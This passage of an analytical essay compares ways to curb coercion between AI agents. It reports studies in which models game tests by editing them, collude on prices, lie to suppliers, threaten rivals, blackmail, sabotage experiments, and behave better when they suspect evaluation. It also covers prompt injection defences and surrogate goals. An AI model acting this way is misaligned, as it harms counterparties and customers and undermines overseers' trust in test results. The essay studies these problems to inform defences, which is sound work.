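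Gemini sabotaged the work about as often when it suspected a test as when it didn't, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. The 2026 evidence also covers only suspicions that models put into words. A developer who learns that a model recognised a test therefore has reason to doubt the result, but can't tell how far off it is or in which direction.

Behaviour also changes with the situation, and testers can only try the situations they think of. If OpenAI had tested its model only with the software and instructions of its public products, it would have missed the far higher rate of break-ins under its research setup. If threats vary as much with the setup, testers who certify a model as peaceful would have to specify which tools and instructions it was using when they tested it.

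Tests before release matter most for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version later but can't make anyone install it, and operators who want an aggressive agent have good reason to keep the old one. They may also retrain a peaceful model to be aggressive, which testing before release can't prevent because the model isn't aggressive when it's tested.

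### Restraints after release

A developer that has doubts about a model can release it with restrictions. It might let the model negotiate prices but require a person to approve any complaint, cancelled contract or public accusation. It can also release the model to a few users first. Suppose a fully released model would have a million opportunities a month to threaten somebody and would take 0.1% of them, making about 1,000 threats. If only 1% of users had it in the first month, it would make about ten, and the developer could correct it before releasing it to everyone else. A limited release tests the model in real situations, so its ability to recognise artificial ones matters less. It still won't reveal behaviour that appears only when huge numbers of copies interact.

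Restraining particular operators depends on being able to identify them. An operator that makes 50 threats from one account is easy to notice, but one that makes a single threat from each of 50 accounts would avoid a rule that suspends accounts after three threats. The "thin" identity that Arbel and colleagues propose, which ties each agent to a known person or company, would let a provider count all 50 threats together. It would work even better if providers shared their records, since a suspended operator can otherwise switch to another provider.

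Like the Dutch law, account suspension waits for a record to build up, which reduces mistakes. But it also allows harm in the meantime, and AI agents can do a lot in a short time. If an operator's copies make 1,000 threats a day, they will make 2,000 during a two-day investigation. A provider could respond faster by freezing only the agents' power to carry out threats while it investigates. The operator could keep running its ordinary business, so a mistaken freeze would harm it much less than a mistaken suspension.

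None of these restraints reaches an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, though other companies can still refuse to deal with agents without identification. Suspensions may also leave opportunities for newcomers, as the removal of LockBit did. Nobody knows how many agents would need restraining or how quickly others would replace them.

### Is it fair to act on a prediction?

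When Greenwood and Abrahamse published their proposal, von Hirsch and Gottfredson objected that selective incapacitation was an old idea under a new name. Judges had long used predictions in sentencing, and reformers had been trying to base sentences more on the seriousness of the crime. The legal objection, as Bushway puts it, is that the policy at least implicitly punishes people for crimes they have not yet committed. Under it, two men convicted of the same robbery could receive very different sentences because one had been out of work.

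Greenwood and Abrahamse accepted that people would dispute the use of facts such as unemployment and juvenile records, and that some low-rate offenders would wrongly get long sentences. They replied that judges already guess who is dangerous, using less accurate methods that produce more such mistakes. That is a fair reply to someone who defends the existing system, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks judges should stop guessing.

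The objection is weaker when a developer retrains a model before release, because nobody depends on the model yet and changing it takes away nothing a user has earned. It is stronger against suspending an operator because its agents resemble those of past aggressors. In the example with 10,000 agents, 495 of the 585 flagged agents are harmless, and many belong to people who would lose sales or miss deadlines. If the test relied on facts such as how new or small a business is, those losses would fall mainly on newcomers, whatever their agents had done.

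Heller and colleagues avoid part of the problem by recommending that cities use their predictions to offer social services, and they point to legal, ethical and practical barriers to using them for law enforcement. Someone who receives an unnecessary offer of help loses very little. A provider could likewise respond to a worrying prediction by offering to review an operator's instructions, and suspend only operators whose agents have made threats. It would then have to accept that some agents it had reason to worry about will make a first threat before it suspends their operators.

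## How well does protecting typical agents work?

Protecting ordinary agents doesn't depend on finding the dangerous ones, just as a better lock works against any thief, including one with no criminal record. Nobody has measured how much coercion such protection prevents among AI agents. Economists and criminologists have measured how similar protections affect theft and burglary, where the main worry is that criminals move on to less protected victims.

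### Cars and burgled homes

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key. The European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from 1998, so whether a car had one came to depend mostly on its age rather than on how careful its owner was. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used this change in *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016) to compare thefts of different car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. They estimate that the device cut car theft by about half, even after counting the thefts that moved to older cars without it. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, far less than a stolen car costs society.

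Protection can also go to a few likely victims. On the Kirkholt estate in Rochdale, in northern England, burglars broke into about a quarter of homes in one year in the mid-1980s. A burgled home was about four times as likely as others to be burgled again. A project led by David Forrester, Mike Chatterton and Ken Pease improved the locks of burgled homes, replaced the coin-fed gas and electricity meters that burglars emptied, and asked the nearest neighbours to keep watch. Burglaries on the estate fell by more than half in the first year and by about three quarters within a few years.

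Kirkholt is weak evidence by itself, because burglary there was so high that it might have fallen anyway, and the project changed several things at once. In 2012, Louise Grove and colleagues reviewed about thirty attempts to protect repeat victims and also found reductions, but usually much smaller ones. Protection worked best when the measures suited the local problem and someone made sure they were installed.

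For AI agents, the Kirkholt approach would mean protecting those that have already given in to a threat, because they have shown other aggressors that threats work. It requires a record of victims, which is less controversial than a list of suspects.

Hidden protection can help people who don't have it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Thieves can't see which cars have one, so they have to treat every car as a risk. Ayres and Levitt found about one fewer theft a year for every three transmitters installed in large American cities. Owners who paid for a transmitter received less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people would buy one if left to choose for themselves.

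### Do aggressors move to other victims?

Measures that protect particular places from crime don't usually seem to displace it. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in particular places. They found displacement in 26% of the comparisons that looked for it, and benefits that spread to unprotected people or places in 27%. Where crime did move, less usually moved than was prevented. But evaluators mostly look in nearby streets, so they could miss criminals who travel further or switch to another type of crime.

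Visible protection seems more likely to push crime elsewhere. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied the introduction of Lojack in Mexico. Ford fitted it to particular new models in some states, so thieves could learn which cars to avoid. Thefts of those models fell by about half, but roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts in states without the system.

Displacement could be worse among AI agents, because an aggressive agent can write to a thousand others in a minute, while a burglar who gives up on one estate has to find another and learn its streets. But a developer can protect every copy of a model at once, as the European rule protected every new car, and leave aggressors with fewer targets. Both points are inferences from how agents work.

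### Refusing every threat

The easiest way to protect an agent from coercion may be to instruct it never to give in. Ransomware victims increasingly refuse to pay, though attacks have kept rising. Whether refusing helps depends largely on what aggressors know.

In the earlier example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of his. Suppose a hundred aggressors like Alice each threaten one victim. If nine victims in ten pay and aggressors carry out every refused threat, as before, the victims lose $190,000, $90,000 of it in payments.

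Now suppose all the victims adopt a policy of refusing. If every aggressor knows about it, nobody makes a threat and the losses fall to zero. If none of them know, they make a hundred threats, carry out all of them and destroy $1 million. The policy reduces total losses only if at least 82 of the hundred aggressors have heard about it and believe it.

Aggressors may learn from being refused. If they all give up after one refusal, the victims lose $1 million in the first round and nothing afterwards. Under the old policy they would have lost $190,000 in every round, so refusing leaves them better off by the sixth round. An aggressor that makes a single threat and leaves learns nothing useful from a refusal, and a spiteful one may continue anyway.

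In practice, some agents would refuse and others would pay. An aggressor in this example profits only if more than a third of its victims pay, so it matters whether the aggressor can tell the two kinds apart.

| Out of 100 agents | Losses if aggressors can't tell who refuses | Losses if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 60 refuse, 40 pay | $640,000 | $40,000 |
| 70 refuse, 30 pay | $0 | $30,000 |

These figures assume that each agent faces at most one threat and that aggressors know the share of refusers. When 70 agents refuse and aggressors can't tell which, threats lose money on average, so even the 30 that would pay are safe, as car owners without Lojack were. When only 60 refuse, threats are still worth making, and aggressors carry out the 60 that are refused. Keeping refusal secret therefore works better once it is common enough. Until then, agents that refuse would do better to advertise it,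 though aggressors can then concentrate on the rest.

### Giving aggressors something harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal is meant to make carried-out threats harmless without requiring the victim to refuse. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. It works in four steps:

1. Bob picks an event that doesn't hurt him and would cost Alice as much as her real threat. In the example, she could burn $500 of her own money.
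2. He makes his agent care about preventing this event exactly as much as it cares about preventing the loss of his $10,000.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn her $500 instead of threatening to destroy Bob's money. His agent is just as likely to pay, so she expects to gain as much as before.
4. If his agent refuses, she burns her own money and Bob loses nothing.

Surrogate goals don't deter anyone, and Bob still loses whatever his agent concedes. Their advantage over refusal is that they leave Bob no worse off than before if an aggressor hasn't heard of them. The aggressor makes its ordinary threat, and Bob's agent responds as it always did. The next table gives the victims' losses from a hundred potential threats, assuming every aggressor that knows about the policy responds to it as intended.

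| Aggressors that don't know the policy | No policy | Refuse every threat | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 10% | $190,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $190,000 | $500,000 | $140,000 |
| All | $190,000 | $1,000,000 | $190,000 |

Alice has to know about the policy and also believe that Bob's agent cares about her $500. Even then, she has no particular reason to pick the harmless threat, since both pay her equally. To encourage her to pick it, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* suggests making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. That brings back a little of the problem with refusal, because an aggressor that doesn't notice the policy will carry out more of its threats. Also, a spiteful aggressor would prefer the threat that does damage.

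Judging from how the idea works, it could also give strangers leverage over Bob that they didn't have before. Few people can destroy his $10,000, but anyone can burn $500, so this would happen if his agent treated every threat to burn money as serious. To avoid it, the agent would have to give in only to people who could have made a comparable real threat, which may be hard to check.

### What worked and what failed

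Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and Filip Sondej, with two colleagues, tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with two versions of the same threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or else it will spend money on spreading damaging rumours about his business. In the other version, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both equally often. The researchers tried four ways of achieving this:

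- instructions that explain the goal
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the right responses
- a three-step procedure that handles the threat in separate conversations
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the middle step

In the three-step procedure, the model first decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message as an equivalent ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Separating the steps matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in.

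Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure came close, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Instructions alone changed them by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

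GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did noticeably worse on standard ability tests when given the simple instructions, mainly because it refused more questions.

In early trials, some models hardly ever gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions before the models' responses were varied and sensible enough to test. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is extremely easy to exploit, so teaching it to ignore them may be a more urgent protection than giving it a surrogate goal.

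All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well follow a surrogate goal more reliably. A bigger limitation is that the threats were scripted, so the experiment measured how victims respond, but no aggressor had to decide whether to threaten the restaurant or burn its own money. The victims also could only give in or refuse. A real agent might call the police or make a counter-offer, and it is less clear what the matching response to a harmless threat would be in those cases.

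### Defences that make agents less cooperative

Making an agent more suspicious can also make it less useful. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They sent one agent malicious instructions meant to cause an explosion, then checked whether the instructions spread to the others and whether the explosion took place. Separately, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

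They compared a general warning in the agents' standing instructions with what they call a vaccine, a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only resists, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive warning | 87% | 52% |
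| Active warning | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

Some results were far from the average. With the active warning, one version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. GPT-3.5 had more explosions with either warning than with no defence. The vaccines, by contrast, made agents safer on average without measurably reducing cooperation, so whether a defence reduces cooperation seems to depend on how it works. A worked example may show a model what to be suspicious of better than a general warning does.

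This study doesn't show how agents would respond to threats. It tested malicious instructions on models that are now old, and it measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents accepted odd requests. But an agent trained to resist coercion could plausibly make a similar mistake and treat a supplier's ordinary warning about late payment as extortion. Tests of such a defence should therefore measure how many good deals the agent turns down as well as how many threats it resists.

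### Vending-Bench and the training Anthropic removed

Worse, the vending-machine simulation suggests that hardening an agent could make it more aggressive. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to run its business, with suppliers that may cheat it. The Arena version is the contest between rival agents described earlier.

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. The newer model behaved better but fell for more scams and negotiated worse.

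Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection too, although other safeguards closed the gap in practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks removing the training probably caused this vulnerability as well.

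#### Threats of a price war

According to the system card, Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour that earlier models had shown. In its own report, Andon Labs found no lying and no attempts to control a rival's supplies, but it did find that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models. Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened a price war against competitors that undercut the agreed price. It told one rival, Eastport, that it and an ally had deeper reserves and that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom."

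Threatening to drive Eastport out of business unless it raised its prices looks like coercion, whereas threatening only to go back to normal competition would arguably have been hard bargaining, since rivals would face low prices without a cartel anyway. If Eastport had given in to the threat to its business, customers would also have been harmed by paying more. Anderson's statement that the threats disappeared from the model without the training is therefore too strong, because the threats to cut off supplies disappeared but others remained.

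#### What later models did

Misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 planned to dictate a competitor's prices by controlling its stock, as Mythos Preview had done. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten, so the gap is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more.

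Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for later models, which the next table combines with those from the earlier reports. The balances are averages from runs in which each model played alone.

| Model | Average final balance | Fixed prices with rivals? | Lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Yes, but less often | None found |
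| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six Arena games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not stated | None found |

Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it. But it invented prices to get better terms. In one case, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. Collusion and lying don't seem to be correlated, so a single cause is unlikely to explain both.

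How much money a model makes is a noisy measure of how well it resists exploitation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, Opus 5's result has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

#### Did the robustness training cause the misconduct?

The published evidence doesn't show that the training in robustness was responsible, because Anthropic removed it together with the training in business skills. The business training seems at least as likely a cause, since a model rewarded for profit could learn that lying to suppliers and fixing prices are profitable. Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and the system card describes no experiment that changed only this training. Anthropic says it investigates how different kinds of training affect behaviour, so it may have better evidence than it has published.

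Opus 4.8's poor results have other possible causes too. When set to reason as much as possible, it finished about $7,900 behind Opus 4.7, but at the next setting down the gap was only about $2,200. Andon Labs suspects the longer reasoning filled up the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and forgot more. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, neither of which has much to do with resisting scammers.

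Opus 4.8's better behaviour may not have been entirely sincere, either. Andon Labs noticed that the model often identified its environment as a simulation, and that it seemed to refuse unethical options to avoid punishment rather than because they were wrong. Suspicion of being tested can also distort measurements of robustness. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th, recalled the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders and bargained weakly, but a model that suspects its customers are simulated may bargain differently with real ones.

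The misconduct of Fable 5 and Opus 5 doesn't settle the question, because Andon Labs didn't say in its reports on them whether Anthropic had brought back any of the training. If Anthropic had, the misconduct would fit its explanation, but otherwise something else must have caused it.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that an agent can be hard to exploit without being dishonest, because it made the most money and never lied. Its result doesn't rule out harmful effects from Anthropic's robustness training, since OpenAI trained Astra differently and a high balance doesn't prove that a model resists threats. A direct test would be to train four versions of the same model, one each with business training, robustness training, both and neither. Running all four against the same rivals would show which kind of training leads to threats, and whether the versions that best resist threats also make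 more threats.

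## When does targeting aggressors beat hardening typical agents?

Targeting works best when a few agents cause most of the harm, somebody can identify them in advance, and others don't quickly take their place. Hardening works best when it takes few resources, covers most of the likely victims, and doesn't just send aggressors elsewhere. A formula shows how these conditions trade off. The inputs used below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI coercion.

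### A simple comparison

Targeting prevents s × e × (1 − r) of all coercive harm, where:

- s is the share of harm that the agents flagged in advance would cause
- e is the fraction of that harm that restraining them stops
- r is replacement, the fraction of the prevented harm that new aggressors cause instead

Hardening prevents c × h × (1 − d), where:

- c is the share of harm that falls on the agents that get protection
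- h is the fraction of that harm that protection stops
- d is displacement, the fraction of the prevented harm that aggressors inflict on unprotected agents instead

Suppose the worst 5% of aggressors cause 60% of the harm, but tests miss many of them, so the agents flagged for targeting cause only 30%. If restraining the flagged agents stops 80% of their harm, but new aggressors replace a quarter of the harm stopped, targeting prevents 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 18%, of all harm. Suppose also that hardening protects agents that suffer half of all harm and halves their losses, but a fifth of the harm it stops shifts elsewhere. Hardening then prevents 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, of all harm.

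| Case | Harm from flagged agents | Targeting prevents | Hardening prevents | Targeting wins if replacement is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prediction | 30% | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Better prediction | 45% | 27% | 20% | 44% |
| One identifiable model causes nearly all the harm | 90% | 54% | 20% | 72% |

Under these assumptions, targeting beats hardening once the flagged agents cause more than a third of the harm. Better prediction changes the better choice from hardening to targeting, even though the harm is no more concentrated than before.

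Even perfect prediction is not enough unless harm is sufficiently concentrated. If harm follows a Pareto distribution and tests identify the worst 5% of aggressors perfectly, targeting beats hardening only when the Pareto index is below about 1.6. If the flagged agents cause half as much harm as the worst 5%, as in the weak-prediction case, the index must be below about 1.2. Violent crime by Swedish offenders, with an index of about 2.1, is not concentrated enough in either case. Ransomware, with an index of 1.1 to 1.2 across brands, probably is. But when LockBit's attacks fell, other attackers soon made up for most of the drop, so targeting could still be the worse choice if others replace the agents it removes.

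Replacement and displacement are especially hard to estimate. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates crime policies in Bolivia, draws its displacement figure from a range of plausible values because the true value can't be estimated from household surveys. In the weak-prediction case, if replacement and displacement could each be anywhere from zero to a half, targeting would prevent 12% to 24% of harm and hardening would prevent 12.5% to 25%, so neither would be clearly better.

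In the fictional laboratory that Lynch and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for 11 of the 12 runs with covert sabotage. But every model sometimes interfered with the experiment openly, and the one that did so most often, Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for only about 15% of those runs. Retraining one model would have stopped most of the covert sabotage but little of the open interference. It is unknown whether coercion would follow either pattern.

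### Using both

If the two policies work independently, using both in the weak-prediction case prevents about 34% of the harm. Targeting leaves 82% of the harm, and hardening removes a fifth of that.

The effects may not be independent. If the two policies stopped entirely different threats, the total would be 38%. If hardening alone would have stopped every threat that targeting stopped, it would be 20%. The policies could also strengthen each other. A smaller prize attracts fewer aggressors, as in the hawk-dove game, so hardening might cut replacement from 25% to 10% and raise the total to 37%. Reports from protected agents about the threats they resisted could improve prediction.

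Whether to use both depends on cost. Suppose coercion does $100 million of harm a year, targeting costs $6 million and hardening costs $10 million. With weak prediction, targeting prevents $3 of harm per dollar spent and hardening prevents $2, so targeting is better value, although it prevents less in total. Using both is best, because hardening would prevent about $16 million of the harm that targeting leaves, which is more than hardening costs. If coercion did only $50 million of harm, hardening would prevent about $8 million of what was left, which is less than it costs.

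### What the formula leaves out

Hardening agents by having them refuse threats can increase harm, because some aggressors will carry out their threats. In the example of Alice and Bob, a policy of refusing threats would halve losses only if more than 90% of aggressors knew about the policy and believed it.

Smith and colleagues also found that a victim's resistance can protect the decision without protecting other people. In the reviews where they told an agent to coerce, it used a tool to cause harm in 65% of runs. Reviewers who rejected a proposal after a threat said 77% of the time that the threat had no bearing on their decision, even when the rejection put a named person at risk.

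An aggressor whose threats fail might also switch to deception. In the same reviews, telling an agent to deceive raised approval rates by 31 percentage points, compared with 6 for telling it to coerce. If we measured only coercive harm, this switch would look like a success.

Hardening prevents more harm than the formula shows if the protected agents would otherwise have passed harm on to others, as hijacked agents can. If every $100 of harm prevented among protected agents also spares others $20, hardening prevents 24% of harm instead of 20%. For targeting to match that, the flagged agents would have to cause 40% of all harm.

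But the vending-machine simulation suggests that some kinds of hardening could make agents more aggressive. If hardened agents made new threats that added 5% to the total harm, hardening would prevent only 15% on net, and targeting would prevent more even if we could only weakly predict which agents would be aggressive.

Targeting is worth less when it restrains harmless agents by mistake. Suppose coercion does $100 million of harm and targeting prevents $18 million of it. If targeting also restrains 495 harmless agents, at a cost of $10,000 each to their operators, its net benefit falls to about $13 million.

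Averages are least helpful when one rare threat could do enormous damage. Suppose ordinary threats do $100 million of harm a year, and each year there is also a one in a thousand chance of a threat that does $1 trillion of damage. The rare threat accounts for about 91% of the expected harm, but there is a 99% chance that it would not appear in ten years of records. Reducing its probability by a tenth would prevent as much expected harm as stopping every ordinary threat. Limiting which agents can control a power grid might help, and so might a backup for the grid.

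### How economists model the choice

Economists have compared punishing thieves with helping people protect their property. Unlike the formula, their models include how victims and criminals respond to each other.

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) models households that each try to minimise their expected losses plus the cost of precautions. Thieves keep breaking in until the effort of one more burglary equals what they expect to take. Which benefits of a precaution count depends on who is deciding and whether thieves can see it.

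| Who decides | Benefits of more precautions |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precautions | Thieves who break in take less |
| One household, visible precautions | Thieves who break in take less, and some go to other houses |
| All households together | Thieves who break in take less, and there are fewer burglaries |
| Society as a whole | There are fewer burglaries |

A single household ignores its tiny effect on the total number of burglaries, so it spends less on hidden precautions than it would if households decided together. It may spend too much or too little on visible ones, because sending a thief next door benefits only the household that does it. The formula for hardening has the same gap between private and shared benefits. Protected agents avoid 25% of all harm, but a fifth of that harm moves to other agents, so total harm falls by only 20%.

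The last row of the table leaves out what thieves take because Shavell treats it as a transfer from victim to thief. By that standard, a concession to an aggressor isn't a loss to society either. Refusing every threat then looks less attractive, because the concessions it prevents no longer count as harm, while the destruction it risks still does. With Alice and Bob, at least 91 of a hundred aggressors, rather than 82, would have to know about the policy and believe it before it did any good. The formula in this comparison counts concessions as harm because they are losses to the victims.

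Victims may also take fewer precautions when enforcement improves. *A Theory of Crime and Vigilance* (Vásquez, 2022) finds that tougher penalties can increase crime when people spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose to theft. In such cases, the government may do better to subsidise vigilance.

A small relaxation of operators' defences would undo much of the benefit of targeting aggressors. Suppose defences stop half of all threats, and targeting cuts attempted harm by 18%. If operators then relax their defences so that they stop only 40% of threats, the harm that gets through is less than 2% below its level before targeting. If defences stop only 35%, it is about 7% above that level. Operators' total costs could still fall, because they would spend less on defences.

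Hylton (1996), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution*, also finds a reason to limit punishment. Once the analysis includes victims' precautions, the best penalty for an intentional offence is lower than the victim's harm plus the cost of enforcement.

Protection has a similar feedback problem. In *Hackers, Users, Information Security*, Png, Tang and Wang (2006) find that each computer user has less reason to take precautions when others take more. They suggest this explains why many people do little to protect themselves even when an attack could be disastrous. Making protection cheaper for AI agents may therefore increase its use less than expected.

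Png and Wang's *Information Security* (2009) may be the closest model to AI coercion, because it compares helping users protect themselves with enforcement against attackers. Helping users always reduces their expected losses, whereas enforcement has mixed effects because users may take fewer precautions in response. The advantage of helping users is greater when precautions and attacks both require few resources. This favours hardening for AI agents, since a warning in an agent's instructions and a threatening message both require almost none. When attacks target particular users, helping them works better for those who value security highly, and enforcement works better for the rest.

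A 2012 study of cybercrime led by the University of Cambridge found that protection can cost far more than the crime itself, and recommended spending less on defence and more on catching criminals. Ross Anderson, one of its authors, argued that a small number of gangs were behind many incidents, so locking them up would be far more effective than telling people to buy antivirus software.

Vásquez expects tougher penalties to increase crime under the same condition, when spending on defence is high. The two conclusions are compatible, because crime could rise while the combined cost of crime and defence fell. Which conclusion matters more for AI agents depends on who protects them. An operator may stop paying for extra checks once threats become rare, but resistance that a developer has trained into a model remains. The assumption that targeting and hardening work independently is therefore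 more plausible when developers do the hardening.

### Changing the situations that provoke threats

If most agents make threats under the same conditions, removing the worst agents achieves little. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, 12 of the 16 models blackmailed someone in more than half of their runs. If all 16 models were used equally, removing the worst one would have prevented less than 10% of the blackmail. But none of the models misbehaved when they weren't facing replacement and had no conflict with their employer's goals.

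Anthropic had deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached and that likely successors held the same views. Blackmail nearly disappeared in the later experiment that gave models an independent way to raise concerns. This suggests a third policy of changing the situations that provoke threats.

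Gomez (2026) tested this on cheating instead of coercion in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty, so correct answers could fail. Gomez counted how often the models edited the tests or wrote the expected answers into their code. Some runs included a tool for reporting faulty tests, some included a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

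| Measure | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The models solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, so they weren't using the tool to give up. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which stated that reporting was always better than gaming the tests.

Models could always report a problem with the tests in their submitted answers, but they did so in only 12% of runs. Their visible reasoning or comments showed concern about the tests in 44%. Similarly, an agent that could complain instead of threatening might need a clear invitation to do so.

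With both measures, six models stopped cheating. Two Gemini models, which accounted for 42% of the cheating at the start, accounted for all that remained. Changing the situation can therefore leave a smaller but more concentrated problem, which is easier to target. It can also backfire. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither.

Suppose 40% of coercive harm comes from agents that see no legitimate way to object, and that similar measures would cut this harm by 78%, the same reduction seen for cheating. They would then prevent 31% of all coercive harm, more than either targeting or hardening would in the weak-prediction case. Both the 40% and the 78% are guesses for coercion, and a reporting tool wouldn't stop an operator from ordering its agents to make threats.

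Competing agents could also abuse the tool. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate rivals. Threatening to file a false report would itself be coercion, so someone would need to check reports before acting on them. More reports also wouldn't necessarily mean more threats. The Bolivian simulation tracks actual and reported crime separately because people who trust the authorities report more crime.

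### Who could carry out each policy?

Developers, operators, governments and the platforms on which agents trade can each do different things.

| | Targeting | Hardening | Changing situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Retrain or withdraw a model | Train all copies to resist threats | Reward models for stopping when a task is impossible |
| Operators | Stop using an aggressive model | Find a second supplier | Give agents a way to raise concerns |
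| Platforms | Suspend accounts | Delay penalties until someone reviews them | Settle disputes between agents |
| Governments | Fine operators | Set minimum standards | Require an appeals process |

Developers have the most influence when the problem comes from a model's training, because they can change every copy. Smith and colleagues think developers could be expected to train coercion and deception out of their models, but not persuasion, which has too many legitimate uses. But an operator that wants a model to make threats can switch to one more likely to comply, so stopping that operator would require action by platforms or governments.

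Operators are better placed than developers to notice particular weaknesses. Shavell makes this point about households, which know their own vulnerabilities and can lock their doors more easily than any official could. A developer can teach every copy of a model to ignore empty threats, but it usually won't know that one customer relies on a single supplier. Operators can also add a reporting tool and a written policy without retraining the model or asking its developer.

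Operators may still spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. The economist Simon Field found the same problem with car theft, which cost the United States about $6 billion in 1985, or $45 per car. He calculated that built-in security costing a few hundred dollars per car would be worthwhile for society, but owners had little reason to pay for it because insurers and the government bore most of the losses. He therefore argued for compulsory standards.

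Similar standards for AI agents would make most sense for protections that are cheap and work for nearly everyone, such as ignoring threats that the sender can't carry out. Governments would have more trouble prescribing defences that depend on an operator's business. Under Shavell's model, they could instead subsidise those defences when operators spend too little on them, or tax them when operators spend too much on diverting aggressors to others, but they would need to know which was happening.
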